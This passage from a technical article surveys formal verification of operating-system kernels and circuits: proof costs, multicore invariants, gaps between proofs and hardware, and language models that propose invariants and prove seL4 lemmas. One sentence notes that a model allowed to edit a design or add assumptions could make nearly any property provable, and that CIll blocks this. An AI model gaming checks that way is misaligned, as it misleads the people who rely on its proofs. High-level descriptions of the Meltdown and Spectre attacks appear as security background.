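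Verus brings this style to Rust. The Rust compiler normally allows only one part of a program at a time to modify a piece of data, so proofs can skip many of the arguments a C proof needs to show that writing through one pointer doesn't change other data. But using Rust doesn't guarantee that a kernel will be easy to verify. Hyperkernel's developers abandoned their first design, which was in Rust, partly because each of the kernel's many entry points had to establish ownership of the memory it used.

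Atmosphere is an operating system that its developers verified with Verus and released in November 2025. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) uses 157 of its functions, with everything they depend on, as test problems for language models. On average, the developers had written 33 lines of proof inside each function, and each function depended on 730 lines of specification. These averages overstate the work for a typical function, because the study left out functions that Verus could prove without help.

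Three loops in Atmosphere each have more than 100 lines of invariants. One of them, which goes through all the ranges of virtual addresses, has 149. A likely reason is that the invariant has to restate everything about the kernel that must stay true while the loop runs. Hyperkernel avoided this by moving such loops out of the kernel.

The same study includes NRKernel's verified code for page tables, the tables that translate a program's addresses into physical ones. The code contains no loops, but more than half of its 204 functions in the study needed reasoning about individual bits, because page tables pack addresses and permissions into single words. *VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024), another Verus project, verified a security module for confidential virtual machines, which don't trust the hypervisor that runs them.

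### The costs side by side

| System | Code, in lines | Specifications and proofs, in lines | Person-years | What the theorem covers | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 of C, 7,500 of them verified | 200,000 | 11, or 20 with tools and libraries | C code matches its specification | Assembly, start-up code, several cores |
| Hyperkernel | 7,419 of C and assembly | 1,264 | Several people for about a year | Intermediate code matches its specification, and processes are isolated | Threads, shared pages, many Unix calls, several cores |
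| CertiKOS, multicore | 6,500 of C and assembly | About 200,000 for a single-core version | 2 to 3 | Kernel matches its specification on several cores | Many features of commercial systems |
| SeKVM core | 3,800, plus a cryptography library | 32,700 | 2 | Confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines' data | Correctness of the rest of KVM and Linux |

These figures are not directly comparable. The 200,000 lines for CertiKOS come from talk slides by Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, which cite a 2016 paper on the single-core kernel, so dividing them by the size of the multicore kernel would mix two versions. Even for seL4, the ratio of proof to code is 20 if one counts 10,000 lines of C and assembly, but about 27 if one counts the 7,500 lines of C that Trustworthy Systems lists as verified.

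Hyperkernel's 1,264 lines contain no proof steps because Z3 did the proving, and its code count includes lines that the theorem doesn't cover. CertiKOS reused an existing verified compiler, while the seL4 team had to build many of its own tools. Later teams could also learn from seL4's experience. So the table doesn't show how much any one technique saves, but an automated proof of a restricted kernel clearly needs far less human-written text than a proof about a general one.

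### Why several cores make invariants harder

With a second core, a kernel call is no longer a single step, because another call can run in the middle of it.

Suppose Hyperkernel's page allocation ran unchanged on two cores. Core A finds that page 7 is free, but before it records the new owner, core B also finds the page free. A records process P as the owner, and B then records process Q. Both calls report success, so both processes treat the page as their own. Running the calls concurrently breaks the ownership invariant, even though each call preserves it when run alone.

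Two ten-step calls running on different cores can interleave in 184,756 ways. Proofs avoid listing them by attaching a fact, such as "page 7 is free", to each point in a call and showing that no step on the other core can make it false. With ten facts and ten steps per call, that takes 200 small checks.

Rely-guarantee reasoning goes further by stating once what other cores may do to shared data. Each core's proof relies on this rule and guarantees that the core itself follows it. In the example, the rule could be that a core must hold a lock to change a page's status. "Page 7 is free" then stays true while core A holds the lock, and the rest of the call needs little more than a single-core proof. The lock itself still needs a concurrent proof.

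The layers in CertiKOS simplify the proof because code above the layer that implements a lock can treat taking the lock as a single step. Gu, Shao and colleagues proved in *CertiKOS* (2016) that every kernel function behaves like its specification under any valid interleaving with other code, according to the abstract quoted by OSNews.

Weak memory on real processors adds a further difficulty. Suppose x and y are both 0. Core A writes 1 to x and then reads y, while core B writes 1 to y and then reads x. If the steps ran one at a time, with each core's write before its read, at least one core would read 1, because the last read would come after both writes. But on x86 and Arm processors, both cores can read 0, because each write can wait in a private buffer while the core goes on to its read.

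A lock that relied on these reads could let both cores in at once, even if a proof over ordinary interleavings had shown it correct. The proof must either include the buffers in the state or show that the code has barrier instructions in the right places to force writes out of the buffers. Page tables shared between cores raise a similar problem because each core caches its own recent address translations.

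### The options for seL4

seL4 can already run on several cores, but without a proof. In this version the cores share one kernel and take turns using a single lock. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney has measured its cost. According to the abstracts of the seL4 Summit (2026), the lock can add around 50% to critical operations, because seL4's calls are so short that the cost of locking stands out.

Proofcraft plans to verify a different design first, the static multikernel. Each core runs its own copy of seL4 with separate memory and data structures, so the copies never interact inside the kernel. Programs on different cores communicate through shared memory and by sending each other interrupts. According to Zhu's abstract, this design scales better than the shared kernel and keeps calls as fast as on a single core.

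It also allows Proofcraft to reuse much of the existing proof. Lewis, who works there, says the main new obligation is to show that the copies' resources stay separate, and that much of this can use ordinary single-core reasoning. But programs on other cores still run during a kernel call, and one could change a value in a program's memory after the kernel checks it and before the kernel reads it again. The proof therefore has to show that the kernel doesn't depend on memory that programs can modify.

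By 2024, Proofcraft had verified the multikernel's code changes for a single core and built a prototype framework for concurrent proofs that uses rely-guarantee reasoning. The plan leaves full concurrency to the last stage. With the shared kernel, according to Lewis, the team would need concurrent reasoning from the start and would have no guarantee until the whole proof was finished. The multikernel is less flexible, however, because dividing memory in advance makes it harder to move a thread or spare memory between cores than with one kernel managing everything.

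Riverside Research has built a prototype of a third design for x86 processors, in which a kernel on one core serves all the other cores. Programs on the other cores run in address spaces that don't include the kernel's memory, and the system forwards their calls to the kernel's core. Kernel code never runs on two cores at once, which should preserve much of the single-core argument, but programs on the other cores keep running while the kernel works. In the developers' summit abstract, Riverside Research offers only a preliminary idea for a proof and asks for feedback on it.

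## What can still fail after the proof is complete?

A proof by inductive invariant concerns a model of a system. Whether the conclusion also holds for a chip or kernel in use depends on things outside the proof, and these can fail in four ways:

- The real system does something that the model doesn't allow.
- The specification allows something that nobody wanted.
- The proof leaves out some code, or some configuration of the system.
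- The tool that checks the proof accepts something false.

### What seL4's proof takes for granted

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, a page by the kernel's developers, lists the conditions on which the theorems depend:

- Assembly: about 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware, are correct.
- Hardware: the processor and memory behave as the formal model predicts.
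- Caches and address translation: the assembly code manages the processor's caches correctly, and this has no effect on the kernel's behaviour.
- Boot code: about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a consistent initial state.
- Devices: only the processor accesses memory directly.
- Side channels: the hardware model includes every way for information to leak. Only the confidentiality proof needs this.

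Heiser adds that the theorems apply to a single core.

The first condition of any inductive proof is that the initial states satisfy the invariant. The proof establishes this for the model's initial state and assumes that the boot code puts the machine in a matching state.

The assumption about devices is hard to meet in practice. Many network cards and disks write directly to memory (direct memory access, or DMA). A driver for such a device runs as an ordinary process but could instruct the device to overwrite the kernel. The developers therefore require verified drivers for these devices. Heiser describes another safeguard, an IOMMU, which is hardware that limits the addresses a device can reach.

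The proof covers the kernel's use of virtual memory to separate programs, but the kernel's own reads and writes also pass through virtual memory. The developers proved the conditions under which these accesses behave normally. Isabelle doesn't check that their list of conditions is complete, so they could have missed one.

Isabelle ensures that no C function is overlooked. According to *Which code is verified?*, a thread on the seL4 forum, the top-level theorem covers every entry point of the kernel, and the proof fails unless every function that these call has either a proof or an explicit assumption.

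### A crash in verified configurations

In July 2026 the assumption about caches turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation disclosed a critical bug in every earlier version of the kernel for 32-bit Arm processors. The bug affects configurations with the hypervisor extensions switched off, some of which are verified.

Programs can ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on a frame, a block of physical memory. A thread could map a frame, then map and unmap a page table, and be left with a capability to a frame that was no longer mapped. The kernel didn't check for this, so when the thread requested cache maintenance on the frame, the processor raised a fault inside the kernel and the whole system crashed.

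The model treats a cache operation as having no effect on the kernel, but on the real processor the operation fails if its address is unmapped. This is not a hardware defect. The developers' page says this assumption is true if the kernel uses these operations correctly, but the proof did not require the kernel to do so. Four months earlier, Heiser had written that the verification rules out kernel crashes, subject to the proof's assumptions.

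An attacker needs a good deal of authority to trigger the bug. Microkit and CAmkES, two frameworks for building systems on seL4, don't give their components the necessary capabilities. But a component that holds untyped memory could create a thread that has them.

The same release fixes a less serious bug in context switching, which the proof also assumes is correct. The kernel did not properly save and restore a register called `PAR_EL1`, so a thread running at the privilege level of a guest operating system could overwrite another such thread's value. This bug also affected verified Arm configurations.

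### Memory that changes without a write

Every proof about seL4's memory assumes that an address keeps its value until something writes to it. Rowhammer violates this assumption. Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges arranged in rows, and reading one row many times in quick succession can disturb its neighbours enough to flip a bit. A program can therefore change memory that it has no permission to write.

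A page table entry holds the address of a 4,096-byte frame. If bit 12 of that address flips, the entry points to a neighbouring frame, which may belong to another process or contain a kernel object. In 2015, researchers at Google used bit flips in page tables to take control of a Linux machine.

The invariants remain inductive after a Rowhammer bit flip, because every step in the model still preserves them and the flip is not one of those steps. Heiser therefore lists Rowhammer, along with radiation and overclocking, among the conditions under which seL4's guarantees no longer apply.

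### Correct processors that leak

Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in January 2018, exploit processors that follow their instruction-set specifications. To save time, a modern processor starts executing instructions before it knows whether they should run. If they should not, it discards their results, leaving registers and memory as the specification requires. But data that those instructions loaded can stay in the cache, and the specification doesn't describe what the cache contains.

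In a Meltdown attack, a program tries to read a byte of kernel memory, say one with the value 65. The processor raises a fault, but on vulnerable chips the following instructions may already have started using the forbidden value. One of them reads from page 65 of a 256-page array that the attacker owns. The processor discards the results of these instructions, but part of page 65 is now in the cache. The attacker then times a read from each page, and the fast read reveals the byte.

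Spectre instead makes a victim program leak its own data. Suppose the program checks that an index is within a table before using it. The attacker supplies many valid indices, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed, and then supplies an invalid one. The processor reads beyond the table before the check finishes, and the value it reads affects the cache in the same way.

A check like Arm's ISA-Formal, which compares the programmer-visible registers before and after an instruction, would not detect either attack, because those registers are correct. seL4's confidentiality theorem has the same limitation because it covers information stored inside the kernel, but not information that a program can infer from timing. The theorem assumes that the model captures every channel, and seL4's developers write of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case."

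### Code and configurations outside the proof

The most dangerous bug fixed in seL4's July release affected versions 13 to 15, but no verified configuration. On 64-bit x86 processors with hardware support for virtual machines, a malicious guest and the program managing it could together make the kernel jump to an address of their choice, and then run any code with the kernel's privileges.

Extending a proof to such code can expose bugs before an attacker finds them. According to the seL4 Foundation, the proofs for MCS, the mixed-criticality version of the kernel, uncovered some of the issues fixed in this release. It isn't clear from the release notes which ones. The entries labelled MCS include a missing queue check in the code for virtual processors on Arm and missing information in some fault messages.

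The best-known search for bugs in verified software is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). It examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, over more than eight months and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Crashed servers, wrong or stale results, injected commands |
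| Verification tools | 3 | Two let incorrect programs pass, one prevented verification |
| Specifications and tests | 2 | Guarantees weaker than intended |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

The connecting code relied on false assumptions about its surroundings. Chapar's servers, for example, exchanged updates over UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate packets, but the verified algorithm required a reliable network. If an old update arrived twice, the second copy could overwrite a newer value.

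Verdi's server mishandled line breaks inside keys. A client could put a second request after the line break, and the server would answer both requests. Every later reply to that client was then one request behind, so asking for the second key returned the value of the first.

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, but they found many in reports on mature unverified systems. Their toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs in the verified systems by testing only the unverified parts, especially the few hundred lines that connect them to the verified code. The study covers just three research prototypes, and it excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so it can't show how common those kinds of bugs are.

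### Specifications that permit too much

One of the two specification bugs was in IronFleet, whose specification didn't require a server to carry out each request exactly once. If the network delivered the same request to increase a counter twice, a server that increased the counter both times would still satisfy the specification. Proving more about the code would not have helped, because the mistake was in the specification.

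Heiser points out that nobody can prove a specification has all the properties people expect, because expectations are informal. The seL4 team's security proofs reduce the risk that the specification lacks an expected property.

A correct specification can still be hard to use in further proofs. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, claims that the existing proofs of seL4 are not enough to verify the programs that run on it. Every kernel call provably preserves the invariants, but a kernel that ignored every request would preserve them too. Verifying a program also requires a proof that its calls have the effects it requests.

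The abstract specification describes the effects of a single kernel call, but a request to receive a message can take several. If process A makes such a request and no message is waiting, the kernel suspends A and runs process B, and A continues only after B sends it a signal. Many unrelated calls and interrupts may happen in between, and a proof about A's request has to show that none of them interferes. Sison knows of no solution for calls that wait on another process. His team is trying to simplify the problem by tracking only a few facts about each process, such as its memory mappings. Other processes in a Microkit system have no capability to change most of these facts.

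### Errors in the checker

The three tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were all in IronFleet's verification tools. Two of them let incorrect programs pass, one when incompatible libraries were installed and the other when the operating system sent the tool a signal, a message that can interrupt a running program. Both were bugs in the framework around the verifier, not errors in logic, and that framework can report a success that the verifier never established.

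Isabelle reduces the risk of a logical error by relying on a small core of trusted code, and a separate program can check its proofs. The seL4 developers think the assumptions about hardware and assembly are much more likely to cause trouble than a logical error. They have less confidence in the comparison between C and binary code, which also depends on the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR. In hardware model checking, the competition's invalid certificates show that model checkers make mistakes and an independent check can catch them.

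### Enlarging the model to include the cache

People can close a gap between model and machine by adding the missing behaviour to the model and proving the property again. The work on timing in seL4 shows how much this can disturb existing proofs.

Suppose programs S and T take turns on a processor and share a cache. S fills part of the cache with its own data and waits. When T reads memory, some of T's data displaces S's. S then times its own reads, and the slow ones reveal which part of memory T used. Memory protection doesn't prevent this, because neither program reads the other's data.

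Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues built time protection into seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 processors. It combines three measures. The kernel gives each program its own portion of the large shared cache. When it switches between programs, it resets the smaller caches and other hidden state inside the core. It also waits until a fixed amount of time has passed, because the length of the reset could reveal what the previous program did.

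To prove that these measures work, the team first planned to add a record of every address the kernel touches to the abstract specification, and to check that these addresses belong to the current program. In June 2026, Sison reported in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* that this broke the existing proofs about invariants, access control and information flow in more than 685 places, not counting those the team had already repaired. This is probably because reading an object had previously left the state unchanged, whereas now every read added an address to the record.

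The new plan replaces the record with the invariant that no reference between kernel objects points outside a fixed set of permitted addresses. If the kernel finds objects only by following such references, it can't touch memory outside the set. The abstract specification doesn't need a new component, so most existing proofs should still hold. The team then has to show that the invariant carries over to the C code, which accesses some addresses that aren't in the abstract specification. The proof for the abstract specification was still in progress, and the C code was to follow, so seL4 does not yet have a theorem about time protection.

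Communication between programs can also leak information through timing. Suppose S may send data to T through a shared page, but T must not send anything back. T's reads can displace parts of the page from the cache, and S can detect this by timing its own reads. The kernel therefore has to clear just the relevant part of the shared cache. On ordinary hardware, it can do this by loading other data over that part, but Sison reports that this still leaks. Verifying this method would also require a model of how the cache chooses what to replace. The team is now using an experimental RISC-V chip that can clear one portion of its cache directly.

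Hardware designers can enlarge their models too. *Granite* (2026) gives a method for proving that a processor meets a contract covering both its results and what information it may leak. The contract is about 700 lines long, and the proof removes the need to trust the processor's design. People still have to trust the contract itself, a simplified model of the memory system, and the program that translates the circuit into the hardware language Verilog.

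### How long can a kernel call take?

The correctness proof doesn't cover timing, which also matters for safety. A brake controller, for example, needs the kernel to respond soon enough as well as correctly. In 2011 researchers calculated a sound upper limit on the worst-case execution time (WCET) of a seL4 call. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) reports that by about 2017 nobody could reproduce the result. The analysis tool had no maintainer, and there were no reliable figures for how long instructions take.

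Sillitoe and colleagues are rebuilding the analysis for MCS on 64-bit RISC-V. The kernel has only about 3,200 basic blocks (stretches of code without branches), but the analysis treats each block separately for every context in which the kernel can reach it, which gives 1.5 million cases. At first the analysis never finished. After the team changed the order in which the analysis processes the blocks, the cache analyses took about an hour.

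The first estimate is 21 million cycles, or about 21 milliseconds on a 1 GHz processor. It uses placeholder values for instruction times and loop lengths, so it indicates only the order of magnitude. To turn it into a guarantee, the team plans to prove loop limits from the C code and confirm the instruction times by model checking the processor's Verilog design.

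## Can language models find the invariants?

Language models have found invariants for circuits that leading model checkers could not handle, and they can write many of the shorter proofs in seL4. In most of these cases, people had already decided what to prove. There is much less evidence that a model could choose a kernel's invariants or write its specification.

In nearly all of this work, the model only suggests a lemma or proof step, and a SAT solver or proof assistant accepts or rejects it. A wrong suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof, just as a poor choice of literal can't in IC3.

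Bad suggestions can still make a model checker perform worse. *LeGend* (Miao and Zhang, 2026) gave an IC3 program randomly generalised clauses at the start of its search, after a solver had confirmed that each was true initially and after one step. The program solved fewer problems with these clauses than without them. Irrelevant clauses slow down every query and can steer the search towards unhelpful states.

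The protection also depends on what the model is allowed to change. A model that could edit the design or add assumptions could make almost any property provable. Su and colleagues forbid both in their system, CIll, and count any run that breaks the rules as a failure.

### Four different tasks

Published success rates measure tasks of very different difficulty:

- Proving a stated lemma: people write the statement and the model supplies the proof. An example from seL4 is "swapping two capabilities preserves `valid_objs`".
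- Inventing a lemma: the model finds an intermediate fact that the proof needs. For the proof about swapping, that was the lemma about writing one capability.
- Stating the invariant: someone decides which facts must hold between all steps of the system, such as the rules about the derivation tree that let seL4 reuse memory safely.
- Writing the specification: someone decides what the system should do.

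For a circuit, inventing lemmas is almost the same task as stating the invariant, because the invariant is the lemmas taken together and a solver can check whether they are enough. A kernel's invariants are harder to choose because the proofs of all its operations rely on them. A solver also cannot detect that a specification differs from what its writers intended. For example, IronFleet's specification let a server carry out a request twice, and the proof still succeeded.

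### Two copies of a controller

Fan and colleagues built Agentic-IC3, which lets a language-model agent propose lemmas while IC3 runs. Their example with two copies of a controller shows what the agent adds.

The controller takes two 8-bit numbers, a and b. On its first step it loads a counter with 0 if a is 0 and with b otherwise. It counts down to 0, enters the done state, and raises a finish signal one step later. When a is 0, the finishing time should therefore not depend on b.

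A single run can't show this, so the check compares two copies of the controller. Both receive the same a and reset signals. Their b inputs may differ when a is 0 but must otherwise match. The property is that the two finish signals are always equal.

IC3 has to exclude a state in which copy 1 is done and copy 2 is still working. Standard bit-level generalisation produces the short-lived lemma that copy 1 isn't done. If a is 0, that lemma fails after two steps.

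The agent, which can read the circuit's source code, proposes instead that the two copies are always in the same state.

The equality isn't inductive on its own. Suppose both copies are working, with counters at 0 and 5. Copy 1 then moves to done and copy 2 doesn't. The proof also needs the counters to be equal, and the following three facts are inductive together:

1. The finish signals are equal.
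2. The states are equal.
3. The counters are equal.

All three parts of the invariant hold after reset. When the copies start working, either both load 0 or both load the same b. Equal counters reach 0 at the same time, so both copies enter the done state and raise their signals together. The invariant has 22 clauses when written over single bits.

### How the agent works with IC3

IC3 calls the agent whenever it needs to generalise. It first collects up to five states or lemmas, so that the agent looks for a common cause instead of fitting its answer to one example. Solvers check each proposed lemma. If a lemma fails, the agent receives the counterexample and tries again.

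The agent can also define a new quantity for IC3 to report. Suppose two counters hold 1 and 7 in one state, 5 and 3 in another, and 6 and 2 in a third. Neither counter has a fixed value, but if the agent defines their sum as a new quantity, IC3 reports 8 for all three states, and the agent can propose as a lemma that the sum is always 8.

The agent can instead abandon an earlier proposal. In a check on two copies of a floating-point adder, it had required the copies' second inputs to be equal as soon as the first input was non-zero. The search then returned a state in which the adder had loaded only its first input, so the agent limited its claim to later stages of the calculation, which led to a proof.

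Fan and colleagues switched off each of these features in turn on the ten problems that the full system had solved. When the agent saw only one item at a time, it still solved all ten but made 515 proposals instead of 137. When the agent could not abandon proposals, one processor check took 1,704 seconds instead of 162. These comparisons use single runs, so chance may explain some of the differences.

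### Ten problems out of fourteen

Agentic-IC3 solved 10 of 14 problems, each within an hour. rIC3 and A-IC3 solved five each, and the bit-level engine of Pono, the model checker Agentic-IC3 is built on, solved none. Agentic-IC3 was the only one of the four programs to solve an arbiter, a floating-point divider, and one check each on the open-source processors NERV and PicoRV32. It solved the PicoRV32 check in 42 seconds.

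Fan and colleagues mostly chose problems that are hard for conventional IC3 programs, so rIC3's score of five out of 14 is a poor measure of its general strength. On one of the easier problems, rIC3 took 3 seconds and Agentic-IC3 took 21.

The programs also had unequal computing resources. Each run had one processor core and 16 GB of memory, but Agentic-IC3 could call GPT-5.6 Sol, a large OpenAI model. Agentic-IC3 spent 87% of its total time on the ten solved problems waiting for the model's answers. The comparison doesn't count the computing used to produce those answers, and rIC3 didn't have the 16 threads it uses in competition.

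All four failures were processor checks, three on PicoRV32 (multiplication, subtraction and the registers) and one on SERV, another open-source core (addition). In the subtraction check, the agent repeatedly mixed up values from different instructions, or assumed that a result had arrived before the circuit had recorded it. An extra register that stored an instruction's inputs until it finished would make the right lemma easier to state, but the agent can only define quantities from the current state.

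### Writing helper assertions into the design

CIll solved two of those problems, PicoRV32's subtraction and register checks, but took about 3.5 and 2.6 hours. Its model, GPT-5.2, writes helper assertions (extra properties that should help prove the original one) into the circuit's source code. Bounded model checking first looks for a run that violates them. IC3 then tries to prove each assertion within a time limit, and k-induction takes over if IC3 can't. If k-induction also fails, the model receives the counterexample to induction and can choose which signals to look up.

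Su and colleagues used 222 checks from RISCV-Formal, a framework that turns the rules of the RISC-V instruction set into properties of a processor. Two configurations of rIC3, together with AVR, solved 146 of them with a five-hour limit per property. CIll proved 42 of the remaining 76 within five hours and one more in about six. These 43 were all the remaining checks on the NERV and PicoRV32 processors, but the checks for multiplication and division replace the arithmetic with simpler operations. CIll failed all eight checks that used the real arithmetic, because its IC3 engine works on single bits.

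It also failed all 33 remaining checks on SERV, whose source code is only about a quarter longer than PicoRV32's. SERV handles numbers one bit at a time, so an addition takes roughly one cycle per bit. The shortest run that exposes a false assertion can be close to 100 cycles long. Bounded checking often stops before reaching that length, so the model gets no counterexample showing that its assertion is wrong.

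Proofs for one instruction often helped with another. Starting from the assertions for addition, CIll proved subtraction on PicoRV32 in 30 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours from scratch. People had to match up the variable names by hand.

### Improving the search itself

Other projects leave the lemmas to IC3 and improve how it looks for them. They don't need a language model while the checker runs.

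LeGend uses a small neural network trained on clauses from known invariants. For each counterexample to induction, the network predicts which literals to keep. A solver checks the resulting clauses before IC3 starts from them.

A-IC3 uses a simple learning algorithm to decide how much effort to spend on each generalisation. It chooses among seven settings and learns during the run which ones produce short clauses that IC3 can push forward. Zhou and colleagues found that it solved 653 of 914 problems, compared with 603 for standard rIC3 and 629 for the best of rIC3's existing alternatives.

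In *IC3-Evolve*, a language model rewrites Bradley's reference program over 200 rounds. The final version solved 94 of 100 unseen competition problems, up from 75. Some of this gain comes from a better SAT solver, since the original program solved 85 with the same solver. Of 302 industrial problems, the final version solved 225 and the next best program solved 198.

During the rewriting, the model proposed a change to how the program cleans up its clauses. The change would have let the program solve nine more problems, but the system rejected it because it failed the check on certificates and counterexample traces. This check covers only the 100 problems used during development, so anyone using the final program should still check the certificate for each new proof.

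| System | What it automates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic-IC3 | Proposing lemmas during the search | 10 of 14 problems, against 5 for rIC3 |
| CIll | Writing helper assertions | 42 of 76 checks that other programs had left unsolved |
| LeGend | Predicting which literals to keep | 181 of 200 problems instead of 166 with one engine, 182 instead of 160 with another |
| A-IC3 | Choosing the effort for each generalisation | 653 of 914 problems, against 629 |
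| *IC3-Evolve* | Rewriting the checker's code | 94 of 100 unseen problems, against 75 |

### Proofs about seL4

For seL4, most studies have measured only how often a model can prove a lemma that people have already stated.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 200,000 proof steps, each with an explanation. Their system, AutoReal, proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%) drawn from all ten parts of the seL4 proof with up to 256 attempts at each theorem, and 37.12% with five attempts. The 341 proofs average only about two steps each (670 in total).

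For each theorem, AutoReal also received the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof. It proved 57 of the 105 theorems from the part about invariants with this help and 24 without it. Much of the difficulty is therefore knowing which facts to use. A person proving something new would have to find or invent them.

Zhang and colleagues compare their result with Selene's, an earlier study in which GPT-4 proved 27.06% of 340 seL4 theorems. The two studies used different theorems, and the choice of theorems can greatly affect the success rate. When He and colleagues ran Selene's method with GPT-4o on their own test theorems, it proved 5.6% of them.

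He and colleagues' own system proved 77.6% of those theorems. A small trained model suggests up to 128 next steps at a time, Isabelle tries them, and other tools discard any resulting goals that have counterexamples. In one proof about adding signed numbers, the model suggested 8,445 steps. About 44% led to goals the search had already reached, and over half of the remaining goals were false.

If the search fails, the system calls Sledgehammer, an existing Isabelle tool that passes goals to automatic provers. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3% of the theorems, about half as many as the new system. The system's success rate fell to around 20% on the 393 theorems whose human proofs had more than ten lines. The theorems it proved account for 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs.

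In *PROMISE*, Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026) search existing proofs for places where the goals changed in a similar way, and show those steps to the model. They report gains of up to 26 percentage points over earlier methods. Results were nearly the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small open model, which suggests that the retrieved steps matter more than the choice between those two models.

None of these seL4 success rates comes from a model released in late 2026. In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, failed to prove the theorem about swapping capabilities, even after several rounds of error messages from Isabelle. They misused the `wp` tactic and cited lemmas that don't exist. This is a single theorem, and newer models may do better.

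VeruSAGE, which uses functions from the Atmosphere and NRKernel projects, sets a broader task. The model receives a Rust function and its specification, and must write whatever Verus needs to accept the function, including loop invariants and intermediate facts. The study therefore also measures how well models invent lemmas. The best combination of model and agent completed over 80% of the tasks.

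### Could the models have seen the answers?

The seL4 proofs are public, so a model may have seen them in training. A remembered proof is still valid, but a model that relies on memory might do much worse on a new kernel.

Zhang and colleagues kept the test theorems out of their training data. The model they started from may still have seen them, but it proved only one of the 105 invariant theorems before the extra training, so it probably remembered little. In a study by He and colleagues, the similarity between the system's proofs and the human ones was low and fell as proofs got longer, which is also evidence against memorisation.

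Another concern is that most of He and colleagues' test theorems come from the same parts of seL4 as the training theorems, where similar proofs are common. The model's success rate was still high, at 69.8%, on theorems from parts it had not trained on, but those parts belong to the same project and share its tactics and style. In a stronger test, from VeruSAGE, models completed over 90% of a set of tasks that human experts had not yet finished.

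For hardware, the processors and the RISCV-Formal checks are public, and Su and colleagues released CIll's results before Fan and colleagues tested Agentic-IC3 on some of the same checks. Fan and colleagues switched off web search, so the agent couldn't look up answers, but it could still reproduce any that were in its training data.

### Where people still do the work

None of these studies had a model choose the invariants for a whole kernel or write its specification. Agentic-IC3 and CIll come closest because they find an invariant for a complete circuit, but people supplied the design and the property. The seL4 provers start from theorems that already contain the invariants.

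These tests leave out the work of deciding which lemmas to state. The seL4 team ran into false properties when it added reply capabilities. A model that only proves stated lemmas would have failed on them, and someone would still have had to work out replacements.

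## Does structure, rather than the number of state variables, set the limit?

A proof by inductive invariant requires that a short invariant exist in the language the person or tool uses, that someone find it, and that a solver or proof assistant be able to check the one-step conditions. The claim is that regularities in the system and its property, rather than the number of state variables, determine whether these requirements can be met. Examples and theory support much of this, but larger systems do take more work to verify, and people have mostly attempted proofs where they expected to succeed.

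### Two small registers

The 64-bit counter that adds 2 has an invariant of one literal, "the lowest bit is 0". The same literal works for a counter of a million bits.

One example is a 128-bit register that starts at 0 and encrypts its contents on every clock tick, using the standard cipher AES with a fixed, public key. One step is a circuit of modest size, and the property is a single inequality, that the register never equals some particular value v.

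With a fixed key, AES maps different inputs to different outputs, so the 2^128 values fall into separate cycles. The register steps through the cycle that contains 0, and the property is true if v lies on another cycle. As far as anyone knows, AES behaves like a random permutation, in which any two values share a cycle with probability one half. Running the register to find out would take around 2^127 steps, or about 5 × 10^21 years at a billion steps per second.

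Nobody knows a short invariant for this register. An inductive set that contains one value of a cycle must contain the whole cycle, and a random shuffle of 2^128 values has about 89 cycles. If the property is true, about 2^87 of the 2^(2^128) sets of states would prove it. A short formula for any of those sets would describe a pattern in AES that cryptographers have missed for more than 20 years. They have found such a pattern in PRINTcipher, a cipher for very small chips. Under some keys, its encryption maps a simple set of values to itself, which cryptographers count as a break. Nobody has proved that AES has no such pattern, so the example relies on nobody having found one.

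### Most sets of states have no short description

A system with 20 bits has 1,048,576 states. A set of states includes or omits each one, so there are 2^1,048,576 sets. There are fewer than 2^8,001 descriptions of up to 1,000 characters, at 8 bits per character. Nearly all sets therefore have no description that short in any language, and some need 1,048,576 bits, as many as a list with one bit per state.

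This argument applies less to real systems than it seems to, because an invariant can be any inductive set that contains the reachable states and excludes the bad ones. Suppose that 1,000 states are reachable, another 1,000 are bad or lead to a bad state, and all the others step straight to a reachable state. The invariant then has to classify 2,000 states correctly and can include or exclude any of the others. A random set classifies all 2,000 correctly with probability 1 in 2^2,000. A fixed list of somewhat more than 2^2,000 random sets will therefore probably include one that works, and its position in the list describes it in about 2,000 bits instead of a million. No solver could use that description, but it shows how much the freedom to choose an invariant can shorten its description. The encryption register allows almost none of this freedom, because each of its invariants must be a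 union of whole cycles.

The reachable states of a real system are also not a random set. They follow from the initial states and transition relation that a designer writes down. So the reachable set always has a short description, "everything this circuit can reach", but nobody can use that description to check a property one step at a time.

### What complexity theory says about the worst case

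Deciding whether a circuit can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. A problem is complete for the class if every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it. A program that solves a PSPACE problem translates into a circuit whose registers hold the program's memory, whose clock ticks each carry out one step, and whose bad states are those in which the program has answered "yes". A fast method for all circuits would therefore solve every PSPACE problem quickly, which few complexity theorists believe is possible.

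It also follows that some safe circuits probably have no short invariant. If every safe circuit had one, a computer could decide whether a circuit is safe by guessing an invariant and checking it with SAT queries. Problems that can be solved this way form the class Σ₂ᵖ, and most theorists believe that PSPACE contains harder problems.

These results concern the worst case as circuits grow, so they don't imply that any particular large circuit is hard. Systems with only 20 or 30 bits are always easy, because a program can visit every state.

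### Short invariants that are hard to find

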